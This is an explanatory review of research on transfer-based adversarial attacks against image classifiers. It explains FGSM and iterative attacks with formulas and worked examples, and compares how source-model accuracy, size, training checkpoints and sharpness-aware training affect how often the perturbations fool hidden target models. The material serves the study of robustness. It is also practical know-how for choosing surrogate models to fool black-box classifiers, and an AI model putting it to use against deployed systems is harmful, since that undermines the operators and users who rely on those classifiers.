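# Do more accurate or larger image classifiers produce more transferable adversarial examples?

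## What is a source model, and what do accuracy, size and capacity measure?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the thousand kinds of object in ImageNet, the photograph collection most used in this research. An adversarial example is a picture that has been deliberately and slightly changed so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly gets the changed version wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They changed photographs by amounts hardly visible to the eye, and AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled several of them "ostrich".

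More surprisingly, the same paper found that many of the changed pictures also fooled networks with a different number of layers or networks trained on a completely separate set of images. Someone who wants to fool a classifier but cannot look inside it can therefore build the adversarial picture on a classifier of their own and hope that it fools the other one too. They are free to choose which classifier to build it on, and accuracy and size are the easiest criteria to use.

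### Attacking one model through another

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the target's design and all its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained network. In a black-box attack they know neither. Some black-box attackers get round this by sending the target many queries and working from the scores or labels that come back. A transfer attack needs no queries, which is why Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, think it especially worth attention. The attacker computes the change on a source model, to which they have full access, and submits the picture to the target model, whose internals stay hidden. (Other names for the source are surrogate and substitute; some researchers call the target the victim.)

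Write f for the source model, x for the original picture, y for its true label and J for the loss, a number that grows as f gives less probability to y. The attacker looks for a picture x′ that solves this problem:

maximise J(f(x′), y) subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows to any one pixel value. Wang and colleagues give 16/255 as common practice, which is 16 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The attacker optimises only against the source model, so any success on the target is a by-product.

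Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem approximately with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss.

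Suppose a picture has only three pixels, x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), and a source model labels it "cat" when the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5 is positive. The score is 0.4, so the model labels the picture "cat", which is correct. Raising the loss means lowering the score, so the signs of the loss gradient are (−, +, −), the reverse of the signs of the weights. With a budget of 0.2 per pixel, the attacker changes the picture to x′ = (0.4, 0.7, 0.2). The score drops by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7, to −0.3, and the model no longer labels the picture "cat".

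Two other classifiers also scored the original picture at 0.4. The first has weights (1.5, −0.5, 1), whose signs all match the source's. On x′ its score falls by 0.6 to −0.2, so the attack transfers. The second has weights (1.5, −0.5, −1), so the change to the third pixel raises its score instead of lowering it. Its score falls by only 0.2, to 0.2, and it still answers cat. The two classifiers differ in their gradient alignment with the source, which is the cosine of the angle between the source's and the target's loss gradients at the same picture. The alignment is 0.93 for the classifier that is fooled and 0.70 for the one that is not.

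Fooling the toy classifier above takes a large budget because its pictures have only three pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with n pixel values and weights of average size m, the same step moves the score by εmn, so in a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. For a linear classifier such as the toy one, FGSM finds the worst possible picture within the budget. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

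Deep networks are not linear, and for them an attacker can do better on the source by taking many small steps. Starting from x₀ = x, the iterative attack repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(f(xₜ), y)))

where α is the step size and "clip" pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Researchers call this I-FGSM, IGSM or the basic iterative method; PGD is a close relative. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) used steps of one brightness level, while Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6/255. In the three-pixel example, ten steps of 0.02 end exactly where the single step did, because the gradient of a linear model never changes sign. In a deep network it does, and the iterative attack follows the bends of the source's loss.

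Taking several steps instead of one can help or hurt an attack's success on the target. Using ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, as the source, Wang and colleagues found that the single-step attack FGSM fooled the source on 49.2% of pictures and the target, VGG-16, on 54.6%. The iterative version, I-FGSM, fooled the source on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used five larger steps and found that the iterative attack transferred better for most pairs of ImageNet models. From ResNet-101 to DenseNet-121, it succeeded on 46.9% of pictures, against 33.2% for FGSM. A comparison of source models therefore has to keep the attack fixed, and its result may not hold for a different attack.

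### Counting successes

The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial pictures made on the source that the target misclassifies. For N pictures x′ᵢ with true labels yᵢ it is

(1/N) × the number of i for which the target's answer to x′ᵢ differs from yᵢ

That is the untargeted rate, where any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the adversary picks a specific wrong label for each picture in advance, and only that label counts. Targeted attacks are much harder, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for them instead of ten.

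Not everybody divides by the same number. Wu and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, divide by all the adversarial pictures. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, divide by those that fooled the source to begin with. Suppose 1,000 pictures go in, 800 fool the source, 400 of those also fool the target, and 40 more fool the target without having fooled the source. The rate is 44% by the one rule and 50% by the other, and the gap widens for sources that are hard to attack. Wu and colleagues also restrict their ImageNet tests to pictures that every model in the experiment labels correctly, so that the target's ordinary mistakes do not pass for successes. (Szegedy and colleagues report, next to the error rates, the average distortion that each attack needed.)

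### Accuracy, size, capacity and complexity

Test accuracy is the share of held-out pictures that a model labels correctly. Size is a count, of parameters or of layers. Both are easy to look up. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the catalogue of a widely used software library, lists accuracies and parameter counts for dozens of ImageNet classifiers, among them these eight:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
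|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 69.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 143.7 | 72.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 | 74.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 77.7 |

The five ResNets form a model family because they share a design and differ mainly in depth. Within this family, larger models are more accurate, but this doesn't always hold across families. A model with more layers can also have fewer parameters. DenseNet-121 has about six times as many layers as VGG-19 but an eighteenth as many parameters. Accuracy can vary even when design and size stay the same, as when a newer training recipe raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 80.9% without adding parameters.

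The rank correlation between size and accuracy measures how closely the order of the models by size matches their order by accuracy. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. One very large model such as VGG-19 cannot dominate the result, as it can with Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of their order. The rank correlation is 1 for the five ResNets and 0.02 for all eight models.

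Capacity is the range of functions that a model can fit. Strictly, it is a property of a class of models, meaning all the models that one design can produce under different parameter settings. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress this point in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* and warn against inferring capacity from a parameter count. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, yet α can be chosen so that the curve oscillates fast enough to match any yes-or-no labelling of any number of suitably placed points. Comparing parameter counts is safer within a family of models. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* that a deeper network has at least as much capacity as its shallower relative, because the extra layers can pass their input along unchanged. Wu and colleagues also use the number of parameters to compare capacity across families,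 though they say it measures capacity only "roughly".

A network's capacity, meaning what its design could fit, does not determine what it learns in training. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. It fitted its training pictures perfectly both times. On new pictures, it scored 85.8% after training on the true labels and 9.8%, which is chance level, after training on the random ones. The two trained networks had the same size and capacity, but the functions they learned had almost nothing in common. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) defines "effective capacity" as the set of functions that a given model and training procedure can reach on some dataset,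 so even this measure does not identify which function a particular network has learned.

Complexity, as work on transfer often uses the term, describes the trained model. The less training has regularised a model, the more its loss varies and the more complex it is. Regularisation is any pressure during training towards functions that vary less. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained two networks to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, each with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, or about 42,000 parameters. One had no weight decay and the other a weight decay of 0.01. They chose the settings to give similar test accuracies, but the loss of the unregularised network was more sensitive to changes in the pixels, so that network was more complex despite being the same size.

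Demontis and colleagues define complexity as the capacity of a learning algorithm to fit its training data, which can be controlled through the number of neurons or the strength of regularisation. A reader who meets the claim that "complex" sources transfer badly therefore has to check which of the two the experimenters changed. Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only between models that come from the same learning algorithm, and their measure depends on gradients, which commercial services do not disclose. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) could confirm their conclusions about gradient size only on local targets.

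### How a study can test a predictor

To test whether accuracy, size or capacity predicts transfer success, researchers can compare models within a family, correlate that quantity with transfer success across many unrelated models, or retrain one model with a single setting changed.

Comparing models within a family keeps the architecture constant, so it is the natural way to study size if accuracy also stays constant. Accuracy varies among the ResNets. Wu and colleagues kept it more nearly constant with fully connected networks for handwritten digits, which were all 500 units wide but differed in depth, and all scored above 98% on test images. An experimenter can also widen the layers without changing the depth, as in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made them ten times as wide. The drawback of comparing within a family is that it has only a few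 members, and a trend among them may not hold in other families.

Measuring correlations with transfer across many unrelated models comes closest to the attacker's problem of picking a source from a catalogue. But those models differ in design, training recipe and much else at once, so a correlation can show that a quantity is useful for picking a source without showing that it causes anything. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) adds a regression, which estimates the joint effect of several measured factors but cannot account for unmeasured ones. Small samples are another problem. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 hardened CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstand white-box attack, drew one from each tenth of the ranking, and found correlations with transfer between −0.5 and 0.5. It concluded that a source's robustness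 is not a significant factor. With ten models, though, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level, so these results are compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction.

Retraining one model with a single setting changed gives the best evidence about causes. Demontis and colleagues did this with weight decay, and *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) did it with training time, by attacking from the same network after different numbers of passes through the data. But changing one setting can change several properties of a model. Szegedy and colleagues compared three linear digit classifiers of identical size that differed only in weight decay. Adversarial images made on the most heavily regularised one fooled the least regularised one 71.9% of the time, compared with 22.7% in the opposite direction. Regularisation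 itself may not explain this gap, because the heavily regularised model also had a test error of 20%, against 7.4%, and its adversarial images carried more than twice the distortion.

Experiments also need to check for differences due to chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained two sources with the same algorithm, architecture and data, so that only the random choice of weights differed, and tested 10,000 adversarial images from each on 100 targets. A gap in transferability between a small source and a large one means little unless it exceeds the gap between two sources like these. Larger studies can combine these approaches, but may have too many pairs to test them all. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) has 36 architectures in two training modes, which makes 5,184 pairs of source and target, and tested only a subset chosen to separate the effects of architecture,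 training type and capacity.

### Resemblance or quirks

One reason to expect more accurate classifiers to produce more transferable adversarial examples is that good classifiers resemble each other. Wu and colleagues reason that they all approximate the same true boundary between classes, so the boundaries of accurate models should lie close together, and a change that moves a picture across one should move it across another. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise attribute transfer to different models learning similar functions when they train on the same task. But similarity alone can't explain why transfer between two models depends on which one is the source. With the iterative attack, Wu and colleagues found that 58.7% of pictures transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, but only 15.9% transferred from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121.

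The other intuition is that a larger network has room for more quirks in its loss that no other model shares, and that exploiting them doesn't help an attack fool other models. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a related idea. They trained twelve digit classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and combined them into an ensemble. Images made to fool all twelve fooled the ensemble 91.1% of the time, and images made to fool a single member fooled it 87.9% of the time, so most of what the attack exploited was shared across the classifiers. However, all twelve had the same design, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger networks have more of these quirks than smaller ones.

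The two intuitions lead to opposite choices among the five ResNets. ResNet-152 is both the most accurate and the largest, so an attacker who relies on resemblance would start from it, while one who worries about quirks would prefer ResNet-18.

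## Do more accurate classifiers make better sources?

If accurate classifiers resemble each other, a more accurate source should fool its targets more often. Wu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by using adversarial examples made on a range of pretrained PyTorch classifiers to attack one target, VGG-19. They used 5,000 pictures, changed each pixel value by at most 15 brightness levels, and tried both FGSM and a twenty-step iterative attack. They excluded the other VGG networks as sources because VGG networks fool each other on about 90% of pictures, and this similarity would have obscured the effects of accuracy and size. They plotted each source by its error rate and number of parameters, and labelled each point with its success rate.

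The strong sources had both low error and few parameters. Sources with a high error rate did much worse, and so did sources with many parameters. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, revised the study and added a second target, ResNet-152. Against VGG-19, the iterative attack succeeded on 19.0% to 53.8% of pictures, depending on which of eleven sources the attacker used. The range for FGSM was narrower, from 24.9% to 42.0%.

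In this plot, the evidence that more accurate classifiers make better sources depends on two models, AlexNet and SqueezeNet (a network designed to have very few parameters). Both get more than 40% of ImageNet pictures wrong. The plot doesn't name individual models, but the two lowest success rates for the iterative attack, 19.0% and 26.1%, almost certainly belong to them. The other nine sources are ResNets and DenseNets, with accuracies between 69.8% and 78.3% and success rates from 35% to 54%. Within that group, accuracy predicts success rate poorly. In a separate test with a hundred small steps, ResNet-152 was the most accurate of three sources but had the lowest success rate against VGG-19, 42.9%. ResNet-34, five points less accurate, reached 49.1%, and DenseNet-121, four points less accurate, reached 56.5%.

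Accuracy explains even less when the target is ResNet-152. Of the ten sources (now with the VGG networks and without the ResNets), four succeed on 45% to 51% of pictures and six on less than 15%. The same study's results for named pairs indicate which sources are in each group. DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-152 on 50.1% of pictures, VGG-13 on 14.3%, and VGG-19 on 16.7%, although VGG-19 is within about two points of DenseNet-121 in accuracy. The upper group must therefore be the four DenseNets. The lower group includes the VGG networks, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, even though the VGG networks are more than ten points more accurate than the other two.

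Architecture, size and training recipe vary along with accuracy here, as in any comparison across a catalogue. The two inaccurate sources did badly against both targets, but some accurate sources did just as badly against one target.

### Same answers, different gradients

Wu and colleagues argue that accurate classifiers make better sources because their decision boundaries are similar. In 2018 they wrote that a model with low accuracy must have a relatively different boundary. In 2020 Wu and Zhu wrote only that they "suspect" boundary similarity is the reason.

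The argument has a gap. Test accuracy depends on a classifier's outputs for natural pictures, but an attack follows the gradient, which also depends on how those outputs would change if a picture changed in ways that natural pictures never do. Suppose that pictures have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and that x₂ is exactly 0.5 in every natural picture. One classifier outputs "cat" when x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5 is positive, and another does so when x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 is positive. On natural pictures both scores equal x₁ − 0.5, so the two classifiers always agree and have the same accuracy.

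Both classifiers score the cat picture (0.7, 0.5) at 0.2. An attacker who uses the first classifier as the source, with a budget of 0.1, lowers both pixels to get (0.6, 0.4). The source's score drops to −0.1, so the attack works on the source. The other classifier's score rises to 0.3, which makes it more confident that the picture shows a cat. The two classifiers are equally accurate, but their gradient alignment is −0.6.

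Natural photographs also occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and accurate networks do differ outside it. Wu and Zhu measured the gradient alignment of two pairs of accurate ImageNet networks and found averages of about 0.2 at most, even after smoothing the source's gradient to bring it closer to the target's. That is far above the roughly 0.003 typical of two random directions in a space of 150,000 pixel values, but far below 1, the value for identical directions.

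Models of similar accuracy can also have different decision boundaries. Wu and colleagues changed one photograph along two directions derived from ResNet-34's gradient. A small change in either direction flipped ResNet-34's prediction. DenseNet-121 is about as accurate, but only one of the directions easily flipped its prediction, and even a large change in the other did not flip it. So accurate models share some of the directions in which they are vulnerable, but an attacker can't tell from a source's accuracy how much of its gradient points along the shared ones.

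### The case of LeNet

Wu and colleagues found a much larger gap on CIFAR-10. They compared LeNet (76.9% accuracy), a small convolutional network with a 1990s design, with ResNet-20 (92.4%) and a DenseNet (94.2%). The perturbation budget was 10 brightness levels.

| Source | Target | FGSM success (%) | Iterative success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | ResNet-20 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| LeNet | DenseNet | 28.7 | 30.6 |
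| ResNet-20 | DenseNet | 71.6 | 85.9 |
| DenseNet | ResNet-20 | 72.0 | 92.9 |
| ResNet-20 | LeNet | 25.4 | 24.9 |
| DenseNet | LeNet | 26.0 | 25.9 |

Adversarial examples transfer between the two accurate networks two to three times as often as they transfer from LeNet to either of them. Wu and colleagues think this is probably because LeNet's low accuracy leaves its decision boundary far from the other two networks' boundaries. The last two rows fit that explanation, because adversarial examples should transfer badly in both directions between networks with very different boundaries.

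The success rates of 25% and 26% may even overstate how much transfers to LeNet. LeNet mislabels 23.1% of CIFAR-10 test pictures without any attack, and Wu and colleagues mention removing mislabeled pictures only for ImageNet. If they kept them for CIFAR-10, those success rates are barely above LeNet's ordinary error rate, and almost nothing transferred. LeNet's own adversarial images would still have added more than twenty percentage points to the error of the two accurate networks.

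LeNet differs from the others in design, depth and size as well as accuracy, so the table can't show which of these makes it a poor source. It does show that being small isn't enough to make a model a good source. Wu and colleagues recommend smaller sources, but only among models that all have good test performance.

### Attacking from an unfinished network

Comparing copies of a network saved at different points in one training run varies accuracy without changing the architecture. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, and saved a copy, called a checkpoint, after each epoch. They counted a network as fully trained at the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out images, which always fell between epochs 80 and 89. An undertrained checkpoint is an earlier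 one with a higher loss. They used every second checkpoint to craft adversarial examples against separately trained targets, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels out of 255.

For every attack they tried, some undertrained checkpoint was a better source than the fully trained network. With ResNet-18 as the source and the iterative attack, adversarial examples from the fully trained network made the five targets misclassify between 65% and 78% of pictures, while those from the best undertrained checkpoint made them misclassify between 94% and 98%. About five percentage points of each figure are mistakes the targets make even without an attack. The error rate of GoogLeNet, the hardest target to fool, rose from 64.6% to 94.4%.

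One of the targets in this experiment was a ResNet-18 trained for 350 epochs instead of 90, which made it slightly more accurate (94.8% against 94.3%). When Miller and Vosoughi used it as a source, its adversarial examples fooled each of the other four architectures less often than the 90-epoch network's did, by 3 to 9 percentage points with the iterative attack. This is only one pair of networks, but the result agrees with those from the checkpoints.

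On ImageNet, they found smaller gains for four of the five architectures and none overall for MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices. They attribute the exception to the shape of MobileNetV2's loss. Another possible reason is that their fully trained MobileNetV2 source reached only 66.1% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the catalogue's version, so it may not have trained long enough for its adversarial examples to become less transferable.

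Miller and Vosoughi report accuracies only for fully trained networks (92.2% to 95.0% for the CIFAR-10 sources), so their figures don't show how much accuracy an attacker gives up by stopping training early. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon tracked accuracy and attack success through a 150-epoch run of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Average success against nine targets peaked at 70.5% at epoch 53 and fell to 56.7% by the end, while accuracy rose slightly, staying between roughly 97% and 100%. The best source was therefore at most a few points less accurate than the fully trained network, though the gap is probably somewhat larger on ordinary pictures, because accuracy was measured on 1,000 easier-than-average test pictures that all the targets labelled correctly.

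Miller and Vosoughi picked the best checkpoint after seeing how each one did against the targets, which inflates the result. Gubri and colleagues chose theirs using a separate set of images and targets, and most of the gain remained. The success rate against VGG-19, for example, rose from 26.3% to 44.3%. The effect was weaker on ImageNet. The success rate rose from 44.5% to 51.5% against another ResNet-50 and fell from 3.3% to 2.7% against Swin-S, a transformer network.

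### Accuracy and transfer can rise together

Both studies found the best checkpoints just after a drop in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. To see whether the timing was a coincidence, Gubri and colleagues trained more networks with a single drop at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked soon after the drop each time, except when the drop came at epoch 25, before the network had finished its initial learning. Without any drop, transfer levelled off.

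Accuracy and transfer tend to improve together when the learning rate drops. Transfer falls only afterwards, while accuracy slowly rises. Lower accuracy itself is therefore unlikely to help the attacker. A checkpoint also differs from the finished network in training time and recent learning rate. Miller and Vosoughi found a weaker effect when they trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

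Gubri and colleagues provide better evidence on this point by varying the training method while keeping the architecture, size and number of epochs the same. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model so that its loss stays low even when its parameters shift slightly, up to a distance called the radius. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 using SAM with a standard radius and with an unusually large one, and compared both with ordinary training.

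| Training of the ResNet-50 source | Clean accuracy compared with ordinary full training | Average success on nine targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all 150 epochs | – | 56.7 |
| Ordinary, stopped at epoch 53 | lower | 70.5 |
| SAM, radius 0.05, all 150 epochs | higher | 79.7 |
| SAM, radius 0.4, all 150 epochs | lower | 85.9 |

Both SAM networks were much better sources than the ordinary one, although one was more accurate than it and the other less accurate. The three finished networks are almost equally accurate on the easy test pictures, differing by less than about a point, but the success rates of their adversarial examples vary by 29 points.

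*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reports a case in which more accurate sources transferred much worse. The experiments kept the architecture fixed and altered the training images and labels in ways that often improve accuracy. Two of these methods were Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, adversarial examples from an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 fooled a ResNet-50 on 54.3% of images. The rate fell to 18.5% after training with strong Mixup and to 13.5% with strong CutMix. Across the study, the methods that produced the most accurate sources also produced the worst transfer. Architecture and size can't explain the drop, but the altered training data might have caused it independently of accuracy.

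### Choosing checkpoints by an accuracy gap

In 2025 Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, turned the advantage of unfinished networks into a rule for selecting them. They reason that a network first learns patterns that any good classifier needs, and later learns details of its own training pictures that other models don't share. As a sign of the second stage they use the accuracy gap:

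gapₜ = training accuracy at checkpoint t − validation accuracy at checkpoint t

Validation accuracy is accuracy on held-out pictures. Each checkpoint then gets the weight

pₜ = exp(−k · gapₜ) / Σₛ exp(−k · gapₛ)

where the sum runs over all checkpoints and k is 1. If the gap is in percentage points, a checkpoint with a gap of 2 counts about twenty times as much as one with a gap of 5. The attacker ranks the checkpoints by weight and keeps the best until they account for 98% of the total. The attack averages their gradients at every step.

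Before applying the rule, Li and colleagues discard every checkpoint whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value. For a ResNet-18 that ends at 69.8% on ImageNet, the cutoff would be about 42%. Without this step, the formula would rank an untrained network near the top, because it performs at chance on both training and validation images and its gap is therefore about zero.

Li and colleagues tested the rule on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 source and perturbations of up to 16/255. Against four convolutional targets, attacks using the selected checkpoints succeeded on 89.1% of pictures on average, compared with 80.8% for checkpoints drawn uniformly at random and 68.5% for checkpoints drawn at random from a bell curve. Random draws may include very early checkpoints, so part of the gain could come from the accuracy floor rather than the gap. But the floor can't explain why success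 fell when they added the checkpoints with the largest gaps to the selection.

These figures come from attacking dozens of checkpoints together, and combining sources by itself helps an attack. Li and colleagues controlled for this on CIFAR-10 by giving the rival attack forty fully trained networks of four designs. That attack averaged 98.2%, while the attack using about forty checkpoints of one ResNet-18 averaged 99.9%. Both averages are so close to 100% that the comparison gives little indication of how large the advantage is.

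In another test they trained the ResNet-18 on only 5,000 pictures, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the attack still succeeded on 98.4%. That network must be much less accurate, though they don't report by how much. As in the other checkpoint experiments, architecture and size stayed fixed while accuracy changed along with the training.

### Is there an accuracy threshold?

The findings from LeNet and from undertrained checkpoints cover different ranges of accuracy, so they don't necessarily conflict. LeNet is more than 15 points less accurate than the networks it fails to fool, and AlexNet is at a similar distance from the better ImageNet classifiers. A checkpoint that works well as a source is a few points less accurate than the finished network. Both findings could hold if a source needs a certain accuracy for its examples to transfer well, but further accuracy brings no reliable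 benefit.

The clearest evidence that a source needs some minimum accuracy comes from comparing checkpoints within a training run, because architecture and size stay constant. Adversarial examples from very early checkpoints transfer badly, and Gubri and colleagues found no comparable peak in transferability when they lowered the learning rate before initial learning had finished. Miller and Vosoughi likewise argue that a source must be good enough to approximate the boundary that other models have learned. The theoretical bound on transferability in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* also worsens as the source makes more errors on clean images.

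However, nobody has established the minimum accuracy a good source needs. Li and colleagues set theirs at 60% of a model's final accuracy and didn't report results for other values. The minimum probably also differs between architectures. Their rule implies 42% on ImageNet for ResNet-18, yet AlexNet is a weak source at more than 55%. AlexNet's accuracy may still be too low, or its design may be the problem, and Wu and colleagues' plot can't distinguish the two. Stopping a ResNet-20's training at LeNet's accuracy of 76.9% would directly test how much of LeNet's failure is due to accuracy.

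Above the accuracy floor, the effect on transfer depends on how the network gained its accuracy. Longer ordinary training and strong augmentation made networks more accurate but their adversarial examples less transferable, while SAM at its standard radius improved both accuracy and transfer. None of these experiments changed accuracy alone, and probably no experiment could, because a network has to learn a different function to become more accurate. An attacker choosing from a catalogue of classifiers can therefore use accuracy to rule out the weakest, but it is a poor way to choose among the rest. For example, ResNet-18, at 69.8% accuracy, is already well above AlexNet, so ResNet-152's extra 8.5 points are not in themselves a reason to prefer it.

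## Do smaller models of the same family make better sources?

A large network such as ResNet-152 may be a worse source than a smaller one from the same family, such as ResNet-18. When Wu and colleagues compared sources on ImageNet, they found it "somewhat strange" that adversarial examples from deeper networks seemed to transfer worse. They checked the finding on two smaller datasets, using networks of the same design but different depths.

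### Digit networks and small ResNets

One experiment used fully connected networks with 0, 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits. Adversarial images were made on each network with FGSM and tested on every other network. The attack could change each pixel by up to 40 brightness levels out of 255. The table shows the percentage of adversarial images that fooled each target. The parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes.

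| Hidden layers in source | Parameters | Target with 0 | Target with 2 | Target with 4 | Target with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,850 | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 648,010 | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 1,149,010 | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 |
| 8 | 2,151,010 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – |

The attack success rate falls against every target as the source gets deeper, from about 63% with no hidden layers to about 30% with eight. The target's depth matters much less, since the success rate for any one source varies by no more than five points across targets.

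Similarity between the networks can't explain this order. The eight-layer network is more similar to the four-layer network than to the one with no hidden layers. But images made on the four-layer network fooled the eight-layer network 44.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for images made on the network with no hidden layers.

The network in the top row has no hidden layers, so it is a linear classifier. Wu and colleagues state that all their digit networks scored above 98% on test images, which is hard to believe for a linear classifier, since one that Szegedy and colleagues trained got 7.4% of test images wrong. The best source in the table was therefore probably the least accurate as well as the smallest, so its row doesn't isolate the effect of size. The trend from two to eight layers remains without that row.

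The attack is also a problem, because FGSM takes a single step, which may fail even on the source model if a deep network's loss curves sharply. Wu and colleagues don't report how often each attack fooled its own source, so we can't tell whether the deep networks' perturbations worked only on the networks that produced them or hardly worked at all.

On CIFAR-10, they repeated the test with three ResNets and added a DenseNet as a target. They used FGSM again, but with a budget of 10 levels.

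| Source | Source accuracy (%) | Target ResNet-20 | Target ResNet-44 | Target ResNet-56 | Target DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.4 | – | 70.4 | 64.0 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-44 | 93.7 | 65.4 | – | 57.1 | 65.8 |
| ResNet-56 | 93.8 | 66.2 | 62.9 | – | 40.3 |

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-20 transfer better than those made on deeper ResNets to every target they share. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller model is not the better source when ResNet-20 is the target, since ResNet-56 then does slightly better than ResNet-44.

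ResNet-56's 40.3% success rate against the DenseNet is the most striking result in the table, but also the hardest to trust. ResNet-44 is almost equally accurate and fools ResNet-20 almost equally often, yet its success rate against the DenseNet is 25 points higher. If depth generally made perturbations less transferable, ResNet-56 should also do badly against the other ResNets. Wu and colleagues trained only one network of each depth, so the low rate may reflect something particular to that ResNet-56. Without that result, the CIFAR-10 evidence is that one small ResNet beat two larger ones by 6 to 8 points.

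### Pairs of ImageNet networks

Wu and colleagues also used two sizes each of ResNet, VGG and DenseNet as sources for attacks on ImageNet classifiers. For each source, the table below shows the average over the four targets from the other two families. This excludes attacks within the same family, which might transfer more easily.

| Source | Parameters (millions) | FGSM success (%) | Iterative success (%) |
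|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 42.0 | 48.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 33.5 | 42.9 |
| VGG-13 | 133 | 20.8 | 16.3 |
| VGG-16 | 138 | 21.9 | 16.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 | 43.1 | 57.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 55.7 |

The smaller network has a clear advantage only among the ResNets. The two VGGs differ by about 4% in parameters, so comparing them is a weak test. The DenseNets are a better test because the larger has more than three times as many parameters, but the smaller is ahead by only one or two points.

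Even among the ResNets, whether the smaller model is the better source depends on the target. With the iterative attack, examples made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-13 58.0% of the time, and those made on ResNet-101 fooled it 41.6% of the time. Against DenseNet-161 the order was reversed, with 35.8% for ResNet-18 and 43.2% for ResNet-101. The order also depended on the target when Wu and colleagues used an attack of a hundred small steps on ResNet-34 and ResNet-152. The smaller network's success rate was six points higher against VGG-13, but the larger one's was a point higher against DenseNet-121.

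A newer attack gives similar results. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) compares five sources, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, on eleven targets. Its attack averages gradients over 21 altered copies of each image. ResNet-18 was a better source than ResNet-101 against at least seven of the targets, including the transformer Swin and convolutional networks such as DenseNet-121.

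ResNet-18 is the better source even though it is 7.6 points less accurate than ResNet-101. If higher accuracy helps a source in this range, some other property of the deeper ResNet outweighs the benefit.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens then exchange information in a series of blocks. An extra class token gathers the information used to classify the picture, and a final layer, the head, turns that token into a label.

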